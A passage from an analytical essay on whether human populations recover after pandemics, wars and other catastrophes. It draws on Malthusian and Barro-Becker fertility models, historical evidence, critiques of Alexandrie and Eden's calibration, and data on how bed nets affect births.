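Cities often recovered faster, but they are poor evidence about fertility. On average, the 165 cities in *Pandemics and Cities* regained their old populations within two centuries. Barcelona lost 36% of its people and made up the loss in five years, far too quickly for births to explain. Most towns had more deaths than births until the 19th century, and they refilled with migrants from the countryside. Some cities, such as Winchester, did not recover. It had between 5,000 and 8,000 inhabitants before the plague and 3,000 in 1377.

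### Egypt and Valencia

In Egypt, the plague damaged the land as well as killing people. Jedwab and colleagues summarise Borsch's explanation that Egyptian farming relied on labour-intensive irrigation works, whereas rain watered most fields in Western Europe. With too few people to maintain them, the works decayed, fields flooded and productivity fell. Some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder. Real wages in Cairo fell during the second half of the 14th century and the first half of the 15th.

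The rise in income that is supposed to start a Malthusian recovery therefore didn't occur in Cairo for about a century. In the model's terms, the deaths reduced Z as well as L. Something similar could happen wherever people have to maintain the resource that limits their numbers, and a modern economy depends on far more infrastructure than medieval Egypt did. Even if a pandemic left every dam and power station standing, it might soon reduce resources as well as population if too few people remained to run them.

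In 1609, the authorities expelled the Moriscos, Muslims who had converted to Christianity and their descendants, from Valencia in eastern Spain. Bouscasse and colleagues cite work by Chaney and Hornbeck documenting that the population then recovered very slowly, even though the land was still there.

### How far this applies to a modern population

No modern society has lost half its people to disease and had centuries to recover, so modern evidence covers only parts of the process. The first part, in which a smaller population leads to higher incomes, still seems to operate in poor countries. Jedwab and colleagues report a calculation by Weil and Wilde, who put the share of income from land and other natural resources at 30% in poor countries today. By their calculation, halving the population there would raise income per person by 26%. If the share were 5%, which may be closer to the true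 figure for a rich country, the same formula gives a rise of only 4%.

VoxEU's *How Black Death changed Europe's cities* likewise notes that poor economies depend disproportionately on fixed factors of production, and suggests this could explain why recent increases in mortality have often had positive economic effects. The evidence for these effects includes studies of HIV in South Africa and the Rwandan genocide. These studies examine survivors' incomes and don't show whether the population later returned to the path it would otherwise have followed.

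The most nearly modern estimate of recovery is for Victorian England. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that before the Industrial Revolution, the population would have recovered half of a plague loss in somewhat more than 100 years. By 1860, this half-life had risen to several hundred years. Steam power had made production less dependent on land, which lowered α, so a fall in population would have raised wages by less. This would weaken the recovery even if families responded to higher income as before. Modern families may not respond that way, since fertility has fallen as incomes have risen.

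The Black Death killed 40% of Europeans, and it's also uncertain whether the medieval pattern would hold after a shock that killed 90% or 99%. In *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence*, a population that suddenly drops below a certain threshold leaves the Malthusian state altogether. Voigtländer and Voth, whose work Jedwab and colleagues discuss, describe another way a big shock could have lasting effects. Higher wages after the plague increased demand for goods made in cities. Cities grew, and because they were unhealthy, death rates stayed high and held back the population. In their model, a large enough shock can move the economy to a new steady state, so scarce land does not guarantee a full recovery.

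The weakening since 1760 is less damaging to the astronomical waste argument than it may look. Half-lives of several hundred years and of 10,000 years are both short compared with a million years, and the table above gives ratios under 0.02 for both. The ratio would be close to 1 only if births almost completely stopped responding to a smaller population. If scarcer labour and higher wages led people to have fewer children, the ratio could rise above 1.

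## Population governed by parents' economic choices

In the Malthusian model, survivors have more children because they are richer. But higher wages also make it more expensive to take time off work to raise a child. The Barro-Becker model includes both effects. In it, parents decide how many children to have by weighing their own consumption against their children's number and welfare. Alexandrie and Eden call it the workhorse model of modern fertility and use it to reach their most striking result, that a large pandemic could have a long-term value ratio well above 1.

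In *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth*, Barro and Becker (1989) set the model in a closed economy, where wages, interest rates, saving and population growth all depend on one another. They also used it to study sudden changes in population and capital.

### What the parents choose

Each generation of adults lives for one period, which Alexandrie and Eden set at 25 years. The utility of a person in generation t is

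u_t = c_t^σ + α n_t^(1−ε) u_(t+1).

Here c_t is the person's own consumption, n_t is the number of children per person, and u_(t+1) is the utility each child will have. Since every child has two parents, n_t = 1 means two children per couple, which is replacement fertility in this model. Each child's utility includes the utility of their own children, and so on, so parents indirectly care about all their descendants.

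Both exponents lie between 0 and 1, so consumption and number of children both have diminishing returns. With σ at 0.3, doubling consumption raises the first term by only 23%. With ε at 0.288, going from one child to two raises the second term by only 64%. The parameter α sets how much parents care about their children relative to themselves.

Parents also face a budget constraint. Without technological progress, it is

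w_t + (1 + r_t)k_t = c_t + n_t(a + b w_t) + n_t k_(t+1).

The left side is everything a person has to spend: a full-time wage w_t, plus inherited capital k_t and the return on it. The right side is what the money goes on: the parent's own consumption, the cost of raising the children and the capital left to each of them. Raising a child takes a fixed amount of goods, a, and a fraction b of the parent's working time, which Alexandrie and Eden set at 0.16, or four years out of 25. Only the time cost rises with the wage.

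Total output is

Y_t = A (N_t k_t)^ζ (N_t(1 − b n_t))^(1−ζ),

where N_t is the number of people, N_t k_t is all the capital they own, and N_t(1 − b n_t) is the labour left over after childcare. A is productivity. The exponent ζ is capital's share of income, about one third. Because the two exponents add up to one, production has constant returns to scale, so twice as many people with twice as much capital produce twice as much. There is no land in the equation, and therefore no ceiling on population.

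### Richer parents, dearer children

With ζ at one third, a pandemic that kills half the population and spares the capital raises wages by about 26%.

Economists split the effect on births into two parts. The income effect is that richer people can afford more children. The substitution effect is that each year spent on childcare now costs 26% more in lost earnings, so people have a reason to work more and have fewer children. Which effect is stronger depends on people's preferences and on how much of the cost of raising a child is lost earnings.

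In the simplest model in Hannusch and Yum's *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice* (2026), people live only on wages and raising children takes only time. If utility is logarithmic in both consumption and children, the income and substitution effects of a wage change cancel exactly, so fertility doesn't depend on the wage. Adding a positive constant, c̄, to the consumption term is enough to make fertility fall as wages rise, because fertility is then proportional to 1 + c̄/w, where w is the wage. If c̄ equals the original wage, a 26% rise in wages lowers fertility by about 10%.

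They add the constant to match the data. Among Americans born between 1828 and 1948, later and richer cohorts had fewer children, and within each cohort richer households had fewer children. In South Korea, however, families with higher incomes have more children. So do the very richest households in the United States, apparently because they can pay for childcare. The American exception fits the theory, since childcare frees much of the time parents would spend looking after children and leaves the income effect.

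### Why the population does not return to its old path

In the long run, the Barro-Becker model determines how much capital each person has, but not how many people there are. A parent who gives up one unit of consumption can leave a child 1 + r units more. If population and consumption are constant, the parent will want to change the bequest unless α(1 + r) = 1. This condition fixes the return on capital, which in turn fixes capital per person. Population size, N_t, does not appear in a parent's utility or budget, so the model can be in long-run equilibrium with four billion people or with eight billion.

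If the population would otherwise have been constant, its long-run size after a shock, as a share of what it would have been, is

(1 − s) × n_0 × n_1 × n_2 × …

where s is the share of people killed, n_0 is the number of children per survivor, n_1 is the number of children each of those children has, and so on. Suppose half the population dies, the survivors have 1.1 children each, the next generation has 1.05, and everyone after that has exactly one. The population ends up at 0.5 × 1.1 × 1.05, or 58% of its old path, and stays there. The ratio is about 0.85.

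The population would recover fully only if the factors multiplied to exactly 2, and nothing in the model makes them do so. In a Malthusian world, survivors have extra land per person until the population returns to its old level, whereas in this model they have extra capital per person, which disappears much sooner. They can consume it or divide it among more children, and 72% of capital wears out within a generation. Once capital per person is back to normal, parents no longer have a reason to change the size of their families.

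### The calibration and its peak

Alexandrie and Eden put numbers into the model to find out which effect is stronger. They take σ, ε, a and b from Cordoba (2015) and set α to 0.09 so that the population is constant before the shock. They assume no technological progress because they expect new ideas to become harder and harder to find.

They report that when a shock kills less than about 13% of the population, survivors partly make up the loss, because the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect. Above 13%, the substitution effect is stronger, and the eventual loss is proportionally larger than the initial one. The ratio of eventual to initial loss is highest for a shock of about 35%, at just under 2.4 on their graph. If policymakers have balanced their spending, a dollar spent on preventing such a pandemic would then do more than twice as much good as a dollar spent on preventing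 extinction.

The peak could not have come at a much more severe shock, because the long-run loss can't exceed 100%, so the ratio for a shock of size s can't exceed 1/s. That limit is 2.86 for a 35% shock but only 1.11 for a 90% shock, and it approaches 1 as the shock approaches extinction.

If a pandemic kills 35% of the population and the ratio of final to initial loss is 2.4, the final loss is about 84%. The population falls to 65% of its original size in the pandemic and then shrinks to 16%, about a quarter of the number who survived. Two generations with one child per woman would be enough to cause this later decline, and Hannusch and Yum note that Japan, Italy, Spain and South Korea have been closer to one child per woman than to replacement for several decades.

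It is much harder to believe that this pandemic would cause such a decline. Killing 35% of people raises capital per survivor by 54% but wages by only about 15%. Fertility in the model depends on capital per person, not on the number of people, so a gift that raised everyone's capital by 54% would also shrink the population to a quarter of its size, even if nobody died. In the model, destroying some capital would even help. If the disaster also wiped out 35% of the capital, capital per person would be unchanged and the population would stay at 65% of its original size, four times as many people as after the pandemic.

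Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that there could be catastrophes with a ratio above 1, a much weaker claim than the graph might suggest. They warn against drawing a stronger conclusion from the calibration because the model and its parameters are uncertain.

### Solving the equations directly

The equations and parameters in their appendix do not seem to produce the 2.4 at all. Combining the condition for the best number of children with the condition for the best amount of saving gives

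c_(t+1) = σ/(1 − ε − σ) × [(1 + r_(t+1))(a + b w_t) − w_(t+1)].

The term in brackets is the net cost of producing a child, which is what the parent spent on raising it, plus interest, minus the wage the child will earn. The higher this net cost, the more the child consumes as an adult. This equation, the budget constraint and the condition for saving together determine each generation's choices after a shock.

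For a 35% shock, with α at 0.09 and one child per person beforehand, the survivors' wage rises by 16% and the cost of raising a child by 11%. The cost rises by less because part of it is goods rather than parents' time. The survivors consume 16% more and have 1.04 children each. Capital per person falls from 54% above normal to 11% above normal in one generation, and later generations add about another 1% to the population. The population ends up at 68.5% of what it would have been without the shock, a loss of 31.5%, which is 0.90 times the initial loss.

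The ratio stays below 1 for larger shocks too, reaching about 0.97 when 90% of people die. Rounding in α doesn't explain the difference, since values of 0.085 and 0.095 also give ratios below 1 for small shocks. There is also no second solution with far fewer births, because with these exponents each family line's problem has a single best path.

The answer changes if children cost only time. Setting a to zero removes the part of the cost that doesn't rise with wages, and lowering α to about 0.06 keeps the original population constant. The survivors of a 35% shock then have 0.94 children each, and the initial loss grows.

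| Share killed | Ratio in Alexandrie and Eden's calibration | Ratio from solving their equations | The same, if children cost only time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | about 1 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| 35% | just under 2.4 | 0.90 | 1.17 |

The discrepancy may come from a step in the computation that the appendix doesn't describe. Until someone explains it, the 2.4 deserves very little weight. The claim the paper actually makes still holds, because the model can amplify a shock if raising children takes mostly time. But the amplification is then only about a fifth, and preventing human extinction and preventing a large pandemic come out as roughly equal priorities.

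The rate of return implied by the calibration also looks doubtful. If α is 0.09, then 1 + r must be about 11 over a generation, which is a return of roughly 10% a year. That is twice the rate that Alexandrie and Eden call reasonable elsewhere in the paper.

### What happened to births in the Great Depression

Other economists have used models of this kind to study real changes in fertility. Jones and Schoonbroodt (2010), in *Baby Busts and Baby Booms*, ask how births respond when productivity is temporarily above or below its trend. Their main model leaves out capital, but in it people work for two 20-year periods and then retire.

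They find that if raising children takes goods, fertility always rises in good times. If it takes time, the effect depends on how strongly people want to keep consumption steady from one generation to the next. When that desire is strong, parents treat children as a way of saving. They have more children while wages are high, even though each child then costs more in lost wages, because the children will later work and support the family's consumption. When the desire is weak, parents work more while wages are high and have fewer children.

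Jones and Schoonbroodt measure this desire with a parameter whose dividing line is 1, the logarithmic case. They set it to 3, in line with other work on growth and business cycles. Alexandrie and Eden's c^0.3 corresponds to a value of 0.7, below the dividing line. The preferences that make amplification possible are therefore not the ones Jones and Schoonbroodt consider standard. With a value of 3, temporarily high wages would tend to raise the number of births.

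A low value also seems to have made the original model worse at explaining history. In a related paper comparing the theory with fertility data since 1800, Jones and Schoonbroodt write that the theory's original formulation has not been very successful at producing the effects economists wanted.

The Great Depression gives some support to the higher value. American productivity was about 12% below trend in the 1930s, and fertility fell to around 20% below its own trend. From that fall in productivity alone, the Jones-Schoonbroodt model predicts a drop in fertility of 8% if raising children takes time and 13% if it takes goods, which is between 38% and 63% of the actual drop. Births also tended to fall more in countries with deeper depressions. On this evidence, people who become temporarily poorer have fewer children, and the survivors of a pandemic, who would become temporarily richer, would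 have more.

The correlation between American productivity and fertility, both measured relative to trend, fell from 0.71 in 1901–1940 to 0.2 in 1941–2000. Jones and Schoonbroodt suggest that it fell because more women took paid work, so a boom now raises the wages a mother gives up to care for children as well as the family's income. If they are right, the substitution effect is stronger today than in the 1930s, and evidence from the Depression overstates how much a modern population would recover.

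Another reason to be careful about applying their results to a catastrophe is that a productivity boom raises the return on capital, while a pandemic lowers it. They also find that, with the same preferences, a temporary boom raises fertility but a permanent increase in productivity growth lowers it. The wage gains from a pandemic are closer to the temporary case, since capital per person goes most of the way back to normal within a generation in the Barro-Becker model. The long decline in births as countries got richer is therefore compatible with a baby boom after a pandemic.

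Lasting effects on population also appear in their model, so they do not depend on the details of Alexandrie and Eden's version. A temporary 1% productivity boom raises births per woman by 1.7% if raising children takes goods and by 1.0% if it takes time. In the next generation, births per woman fall below normal by about 90% as much, because the large young cohort leaves fewer workers close to retirement to replace. Fertility then rises above normal by a little less, and the swings continue to shrink. Together, they leave each generation permanently larger than it would have been, by about 0.9% in the goods case and 0.5% in the time case.

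If a pandemic killed the same share of every age group, this model would give a ratio of exactly 1. The model has no capital for survivors to share, so their wages, and therefore their fertility, would not change.

Parents who lose a child may also respond more directly, by having another, but all of these models leave this out. Hannusch and Yum describe a simple model in which parents care about how many of their children survive and adjust the number of births accordingly. If a pandemic killed mainly young children, their parents could replace many of them within a few years, whatever happened to wages. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, each generation has all its children in a single period, so parents cannot respond in this way. Including these replacement births would lower the ratio, but only slightly if most of the dead were adults.

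### Later marriage after the Black Death

The best historical example of the substitution effect comes from the same pandemic that supports the Malthusian model. *How the West "Invented" Fertility Restriction* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2013) studies why women in Western Europe came to marry late, and many not at all. This pattern, found west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste, lowered births by about a third between the 14th and 18th centuries.

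Voigtländer and Voth trace late marriage to the labour market after the plague. With so many people dead, land was plentiful, and farmers moved from growing grain to raising livestock, which uses more land and fewer workers. Women had a comparative advantage in this work and often took jobs as farm servants, which meant staying single until their mid-twenties. Using English data, Voigtländer and Voth (2011) estimate in the working-paper version that livestock farming raised the age at which women first married by more than four years.

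A large fall in population improved women's opportunities to earn, so they had fewer children. This is how the substitution effect is supposed to work, and it happened in a society without modern contraception or careers. The lower fertility lasted for centuries because it became part of a custom about marriage. In the Barro-Becker model, by contrast, parents go back to their old family size as soon as capital per person returns to normal. A pandemic today might also change working life in ways that outlast the higher wages, and the losses could then be larger than any of the calculated ratios imply.

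Despite the later marriages, the population slowly recovered from the plague. Voigtländer and Voth describe a Malthusian economy, where fewer births reduced pressure on the land and raised average wages, and those higher wages allowed the population to recover. Without a fixed supply of land, late marriage would have kept reducing the population for as long as it held births below replacement.

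## Catastrophes that destroy people and capital together

After a pandemic, the survivors inherit the capital of the dead, and the population models disagree mainly about how this extra wealth affects births. A war that destroys factories and cities along with people may leave the survivors no richer than before. Alexandrie and Eden's most general result concerns such all-factor shocks, which destroy people and capital in the same proportion. They find that the population would stay proportionally smaller permanently, so the long-term value ratio is 1, the same as for extinction. This result needs no calibration, so the doubts about their figure of 2.4 for a large pandemic don't apply to it.

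### Why the size of the economy does not matter

With constant returns to scale, half as many workers with half as much capital produce half as much. If there are L workers and K units of capital, the wage is

w = (1 − ζ) × A × (K/L)^ζ,

where A is productivity and ζ is capital's share of income, about one third. The return on capital also depends only on K/L, the amount of capital per worker. Parents in standard fertility models base their decisions on their own wages and wealth, and it makes no difference to them how many other people there are. An event that leaves K/L unchanged therefore leaves family size unchanged too.

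Suppose a world has eight billion people with $40,000 of capital each, or $320 trillion in total. A nuclear war kills four billion of them and destroys $160 trillion of capital. The survivors still have $40,000 each, earn the same wages as before and have as many children as they would have had without the war. The population stays 50% below its old path, so the ratio is 50/50, or 1.

Wages and wealth per person haven't changed, so it doesn't matter here whether the income effect or the substitution effect is stronger. The social determinants model gives the same ratio because wages never affect births in it. Alexandrie and Eden conclude that anyone judging the long-term effects of a catastrophe should look at how much capital it destroys as well as how many people it kills. A war and a pandemic with the same death toll could have very different consequences.

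These models also leave out how survivors might react to the deaths themselves. *Life Course Timing of Mortality Exposure and Fertility Behavior* describes research that links bereavement and exposure to homicide with wanting more children or having them earlier. Demographers still debate how much mortality affects births in countries where few people die young and families are small. If survivors of a nuclear war responded this way, they would make up some of the loss, and the ratio would be below 1.

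### When the losses are unequal

Real wars don't destroy people and capital in exactly the same proportion, but we can analyse unequal losses easily because only capital per person affects survivors' choices about children. Suppose a war kills half the population and destroys 23% of the capital. Each survivor then has 54% more capital, just as after a pandemic that kills 35% of people and destroys no capital. Solving the Barro-Becker equations directly gave about 5% population growth after that pandemic, so after the war the population would go from 50% to about 53% of its old path. The ratio of the long-run population loss to the initial loss is 0.95. It would be about 1.75 with Alexandrie and Eden's published result, in which the surviving population falls to a quarter of its size.

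Suppose that a war kills 10% of people and destroys half the capital. The survivors would be poorer and would probably have fewer children, as people did in the Great Depression. If births fell by 10% for a single generation and then returned to normal, the population would end up at 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of what it would otherwise have been. That is a loss of 19% from a war that killed 10%, so the ratio is 1.9. The 10% fall in births is an invented figure, but the example shows that a very destructive war with relatively few deaths could easily have a ratio above 1.

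Many countries have rebuilt their cities after wars much faster than they replaced the dead, but they rebuilt for the people who were left. When capital is scarce relative to workers, it earns a high return, which encourages investment until capital per worker is back to normal. In a simple growth model with 5% depreciation a year and a constant population, half of any gap in capital per worker closes in about 21 years. A war that halves both population and capital leaves capital per worker unchanged, so total capital stays at half its old level along with the population.

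A steadily shrinking population would do little to change this. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, points out that capital per worker keeps rising only if the population falls faster than capital depreciates. Shrinking populations decline by perhaps 1% a year or less, while capital depreciates by 3–5% or more.

### Land and minerals survive most wars

A more serious problem is that most wars leave farmland and mineral deposits in place. If half the people and half the capital disappear, each survivor has twice as much land. When natural resources account for 5% of all income, as they may in a rich country, output per person rises by a factor of 2^0.05, or 3.5%.

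A 3.5% rise in income can still matter because it lasts until the population has recovered. If families responded to income as strongly as they did in pre-modern England, the population would recover half of its loss in roughly 2,000 to 4,000 years. The ratio would then be between about 0.3 and 0.5 over a future of 10,000 years, and only 0.003 to 0.005 over a million years. Over a very long future, the ratio is near 1 only if scale invariance holds almost exactly or if modern families no longer respond to higher income by having more children.

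Alexandrie and Eden deal with this by assuming that reproducible capital can replace natural resources in production. They may be right about the long run, since solar panels can replace coal, and fertiliser can replace some land. Extra land also helps a small population only up to a point. Jones asks whether one Robinson Crusoe on an Earth full of resources would really have an extremely high income. He cites work by Sasaki showing that if capital is a poor enough substitute for labour, even unlimited capital per worker produces a finite income. He leaves both capital and natural resources out of his own model. If the same is true of land as of capital in Sasaki's work, the survivors' gain from extra land is limited but doesn't disappear.

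A catastrophe could also destroy natural resources, and Alexandrie and Eden give climate change as an example. If people, capital and usable land all fell by half and the land never recovered, the ratio would be 1 even in a Malthusian world.

### Fewer people may have fewer ideas

Constant returns to scale apply to things that only one person can use at a time, such as a tractor or a field. They don't apply to new ideas, which everyone can use at once. Halving the population halves the number of people who might have ideas without halving the number who could benefit from each one. Alexandrie and Eden call this an important caveat and set it aside, citing Jones.

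In one of Jones's models, output is A^σ × N, where N is the number of people and A is now the stock of ideas. The stock grows at the rate

α × N^λ × A^(−β).

More people produce more ideas, but each proportional improvement gets harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. Jones measures how strongly scale affects income with γ = λσ/β, and puts it at about one third, using estimates from case studies.

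Jones applies the model to shrinking populations, but it also describes one that suddenly halves, for example in a war, and then stays constant. In the very long run, income per person is proportional to N^γ, so halving the population leaves income 21% lower than it would otherwise have been. The gap opens slowly because the survivors keep existing ideas. If productivity was growing at 1% a year before the war, and with λ and σ at 1 and β at 3, people a century later are 36% richer than people were before the war, compared with 59% richer if the war had not happened.

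It isn't clear whether this would raise or lower the ratio. If poorer people have fewer children, the population falls further behind and the ratio goes above 1. If families instead keep getting smaller as countries get richer, as they long have, slower growth means more births and some recovery. Either way, later generations are worse off, and the ratio doesn't include this loss because it only counts lives.

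Alexandrie and Eden's calibration offers a partial answer, because it assumes that the stock of knowledge eventually levels off. If it levels off at the same point for four billion people as for eight billion, the smaller population gets there later but ends up no poorer. However, they also expect that maintaining knowledge will take substantial resources. A much smaller population might not manage it. Jones, describing Kremer's research, mentions that the people of Tasmania lost technologies over thousands of years, though Kremer thought such losses had limited importance for the world as a whole.

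The danger is greater if the population is already shrinking. According to Jones, living standards in a small but constant population keep rising without limit, though ever more slowly. If the population shrinks indefinitely, however, there are eventually too few people to find new ideas, and living standards stagnate while humanity slowly disappears. If productivity initially grows by 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, income per person levels off at 60–90% above its present level.

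Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet and finds that a society can become trapped in it. The best policies for a society would lead to ever more people with ever higher living standards if it adopted them early enough, but they no longer restore growth if it waits too long. A war that killed half the population might have the same effect as many years of decline. The eventual loss could then be almost as large as from extinction, and the ratio for a 50% war could approach 2.

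### A package that costs $45,000 per life

Even if all-factor shocks have a ratio of 1, there may be no affordable way to prevent them. Alexandrie and Eden therefore describe an intervention that a philanthropist could fund, which adds people and capital in equal proportion, the reverse of what a war does.

The calculation starts with GiveWell's estimate that saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, then adds the cost of capital for each person. World output is around $12,000 per person, and about a third of it, $4,000, is income from capital. If investors need a return of 5% a year and another 5% of capital wears out, each dollar of capital has to produce 10 cents a year. So $4,000 of capital income implies $40,000 of capital per person, and saving a life and supplying that person's capital costs $45,000 in total.

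The money for the capital has to come from consumption, because diverting it from other investments would not add to the world's capital. The returns must go to the people the nets save, because their wealth will influence how many children they have. In practice, this would mean handing out nets in a malarial region and also transferring wealth there, directly or by building infrastructure.

At $45,000 per life, $100 pays for about 0.0022 of a life. With eight billion people alive, that permanently raises the world's population by a fraction of 0.0022/(8 × 10^9). Multiplying this fraction by 10^24 future lives gives 2.75 × 10^11 additional lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 adds 2 × 10^8 lives if spent on biosecurity and 3 × 10^5 if spent on detecting asteroids, so on these figures the package adds more than a thousand times as many lives as biosecurity.

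Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this calculation literally. It assumes that the Barro-Becker model holds indefinitely, which they find questionable because sex selection, cloning or mind uploading could change how people reproduce. They also admit that the package is unconventional and perhaps politically impractical, and they don't claim it is among the best ways to help the future. They use it only to illustrate that something other than preventing extinction could do well because of its lasting effect on population.

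Even on their assumptions, though, the capital is an odd purchase. It makes up 89% of the cost, and it is meant to keep the extra people from changing anyone's fertility by diluting the capital stock. In growth models that take population as given, investment would restore capital per worker anyway. Solving the Barro-Becker equations directly gives a ratio of about 0.9 for small population shocks with no change in capital. Nets alone would then keep about 90% of their effect on population for a ninth of the price. The capital helps prove that a ratio of exactly 1 is possible, but a funder who believed the model would buy more nets instead.

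It is also unclear whose capital per person should stay constant. Alexandrie and Eden use the world average. In a country where output per person is a tenth of the world average, the same calculation gives only $4,000 of capital per person, and the package would cost $9,000. A child there who received $40,000 would be far richer than the neighbours, which could easily change how many children he or she later had.

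### The price of one per cent of the future

The size of the future does not affect how the package compares with reducing extinction risk, although the figure of 2.75 × 10^11 lives gives the impression that it does. If F is the expected number of future lives, $100 spent on the package adds (100/45,000)/(8 × 10^9) × F lives, and $100 that lowers the chance of extinction by p adds p × F. F cancels out, so the comparison is the same whether F is 10^14 or 10^24, as long as the package raises population by the same proportion in every possible future, including the largest ones.

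We can therefore compare the two by the cost of gaining 1% of all future lives. The package does this by adding 1% to the present population, or 80 million people. At $45,000 each, that costs $3.6 trillion, nearly 4% of a year's world output. Reducing extinction risk achieves the same gain by raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. It is the better buy if it does so for less than $3.6 trillion or, at the same rate, removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction for less than $360 million.

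Both of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates are far above the break-even price of $3.6 trillion per percentage point. Spending $250 billion on biosecurity to cut a 1 in 22,000 risk by 1% works out at $5,500 trillion per percentage point. For asteroids, the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gives a cost of $1.2 billion for a reduction of 1 in 300 billion, or $3.6 million trillion per percentage point. (Neither programme could reduce extinction risk by a whole percentage point, because the risks themselves are much smaller than that.) These prices are high mainly because the risks are so low. Someone who thinks a particular danger is thousands of times more likely to cause extinction should expect a much lower price, but the break-even price would not change.

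Preventing catastrophes that leave survivors may also be more cost-effective than the package. Shulman and Thornley's American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters saves lives at an expected cost of about $16,000 each, counting everyone in the world. If those catastrophes would destroy capital in proportion to people, preventing them also preserves capital at no extra cost. The programme then gains 1% of the future for about $1.3 trillion. On the same assumption of lasting effects, nets without the capital would gain 1% for around $400 billion, provided that the lives they save add to the population.

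### Do saved lives add to the population?

Parents who lose a child often have another, and parents who expect all their children to survive may plan fewer births. If each child saved by a bed net led to one fewer birth, nets would prevent a great deal of suffering but leave the number of people unchanged. Roodman (2014), in *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*, reviewed the evidence on this for GiveWell.

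Births in developing countries have fallen by more than child deaths, but this does not show that saving lives makes populations smaller. Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, the average woman's number of births in these countries fell by 3.4, while the number of her children who died before age 15 fell by 1.6. Contraception, schooling and women's wages also changed over that period, and women who have fewer children have fewer who can die. Roodman trusts comparisons between countries least, since some of them imply that each death averted prevents as many as five births.

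He puts more weight on studies that follow what happens after a death. In Uttar Pradesh, a poor state in northern India, records of about 30,000 births between 1963 and 1999 imply that families had 0.37 to 0.52 extra births for each baby who died in its first month. Across 20 mostly wealthier countries in the 20th century, a fall in deaths led within a generation to a fall in births about 80% as large. In northern Ghana, where few couples limited their families, a study of 43,000 women found that a child's death had no effect on whether the mother had another child. However, the researchers released only an incomplete three-page version of that study.

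Some of the response is biological, because a mother who loses a newborn stops breastfeeding and becomes fertile again sooner. In Bangladesh, the death of a newborn multiplied the mother's monthly chance of becoming pregnant by about 60, compared with about 6 for the death of an older child.

Roodman concludes that the effect of saving a child on the number of births depends mostly on how much couples control their fertility. Where women have about two children, parents aim for a particular family size, and saving one child averts nearly one birth. In places such as Niger and Mali, where couples appeared not to limit births much, he thinks it is more plausible that saving a child averts a third to a half of a birth. Bed nets therefore add the most people where families are largest.

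In *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility*, Wilde, Apouey and colleagues (2020) used birth histories from more than 800,000 women to study bed net distribution in 35 African countries. They compared regions that differed in how much malaria they had beforehand and when they received nets. The campaigns lowered the chance of dying before age five by 11.5%, but they also raised births by 0.71 per woman, or about 14%, even though women said they wanted fewer children and used more contraception. Better health seems to have made them more fertile, and sexual activity also increased.

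The rise lasted only one to three years and then turned into a fall. Women may have had the same children sooner, and Wilde and colleagues say the long-run effect will be unknown until the women in their sample have finished having children. If women have five children each and one child in ten dies before age five, an 11.5% cut in those deaths saves about 0.06 of a child per woman. A lasting change of 0.06 births per woman, up or down, would therefore affect population as much as the lives the nets save.

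The cost of saving a life is much less uncertain than the effect that saving it has on births. In August 2026, GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* described a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert roughly 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 per death averted, excluding what other funders pay to distribute the nets. According to *Are our top charities saving the same lives each year*, GiveWell thinks its estimates may be about 10% too high because some children would need saving more than once. Long-term studies of nets and similar programmes suggest that most of the children they save reach adulthood, when they could have children of their own.

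Using Alexandrie and Eden's $5,000 figure, the table shows how the cost of adding one person changes with the number of births averted. Capital costs $40,000 for each person actually added, so a partial offset raises the cost of the full package by a much smaller percentage than it raises the cost of nets alone.

| Births averted per life saved | Cost per person added, nets alone | Cost per person added, with capital | Cost of 1% of the future, nets alone | Cost of 1% of the future, with capital |
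|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $45,000 | $0.4 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| 1/3 | $7,500 | $47,500 | $0.6 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| 1/2 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $0.8 trillion | $4.0 trillion |
| 0.8 | $25,000 | $65,000 | $2.0 trillion | $5.2 trillion |
| 1 | no one added | no one added | impossible | impossible |

The calculation also ignores age, which understates the effect of saving a child. With replacement fertility, 75-year lives and 30 years between generations, one extra child who grows up leads to an average of 2.5 extra people alive at any later time, because several generations of descendants overlap. Saving someone who is past having children adds nobody to later generations. If parents have one fewer child for every two saved, this correction lowers the cost of adding a person through nets alone from $10,000 to about $4,000. If they have one fewer for every child saved,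 nets still add no one.

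## Whether low fertility will last

About two-thirds of people now live in countries where women have too few children to replace their own generation. If fertility falls that low everywhere and stays there, the population will remain far below what land or energy could support, so it won't grow back after a catastrophe just because survivors have more resources each. If low fertility is only a phase, resources may limit the population for most of the future. Malthusian recovery would then restore the population after smaller catastrophes, and only extinction would reduce it permanently.

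### Three stick figures

In *With a Whimper*, another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Geruso and Spears respond to a diagram by the philosopher William MacAskill in which each stick figure stands for ten billion future lives. If ten billion people lived on Earth at a time for 500 million years, the diagram would need five million figures. But if fertility everywhere settled at 1.66 births per woman, the American rate in 2020, it would need only three.

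The calculation, described by Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) in *Long-term population projections*, uses the cohort-component method, which is standard in demography. It divides each country's population by age and sex and moves everyone forward five years at a time, using death and birth rates to calculate how many people survive and how many babies they have. It follows the UN's central projection until 2100. After that, each country's fertility changes by 3% every five years until it reaches the chosen long-run rate, and life expectancy rises to 100. With a long-run rate of 1.66 births per woman, Spears, Vyas and colleagues find that only 26 billion births are still to come, compared with about 120 billion so far.

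A rough calculation gives a similar number. Where few children die, a population needs about 2.05 births per woman to replace itself, so at 1.66 each generation is 81% as large as the last. If the first generation has 4 billion births, roughly 30 years at today's rate, all generations together have 4/(1 − 0.81), or 21 billion. The full projection is higher because fertility doesn't fall to 1.66 until after 2100.

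| Long-run births per woman | Share of all human births still to come | Year births fall below 20 million | Year births fall below 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 23% | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | 18% | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | 15% | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | 14% | 2240 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | 14% | 2235 | 2270 |

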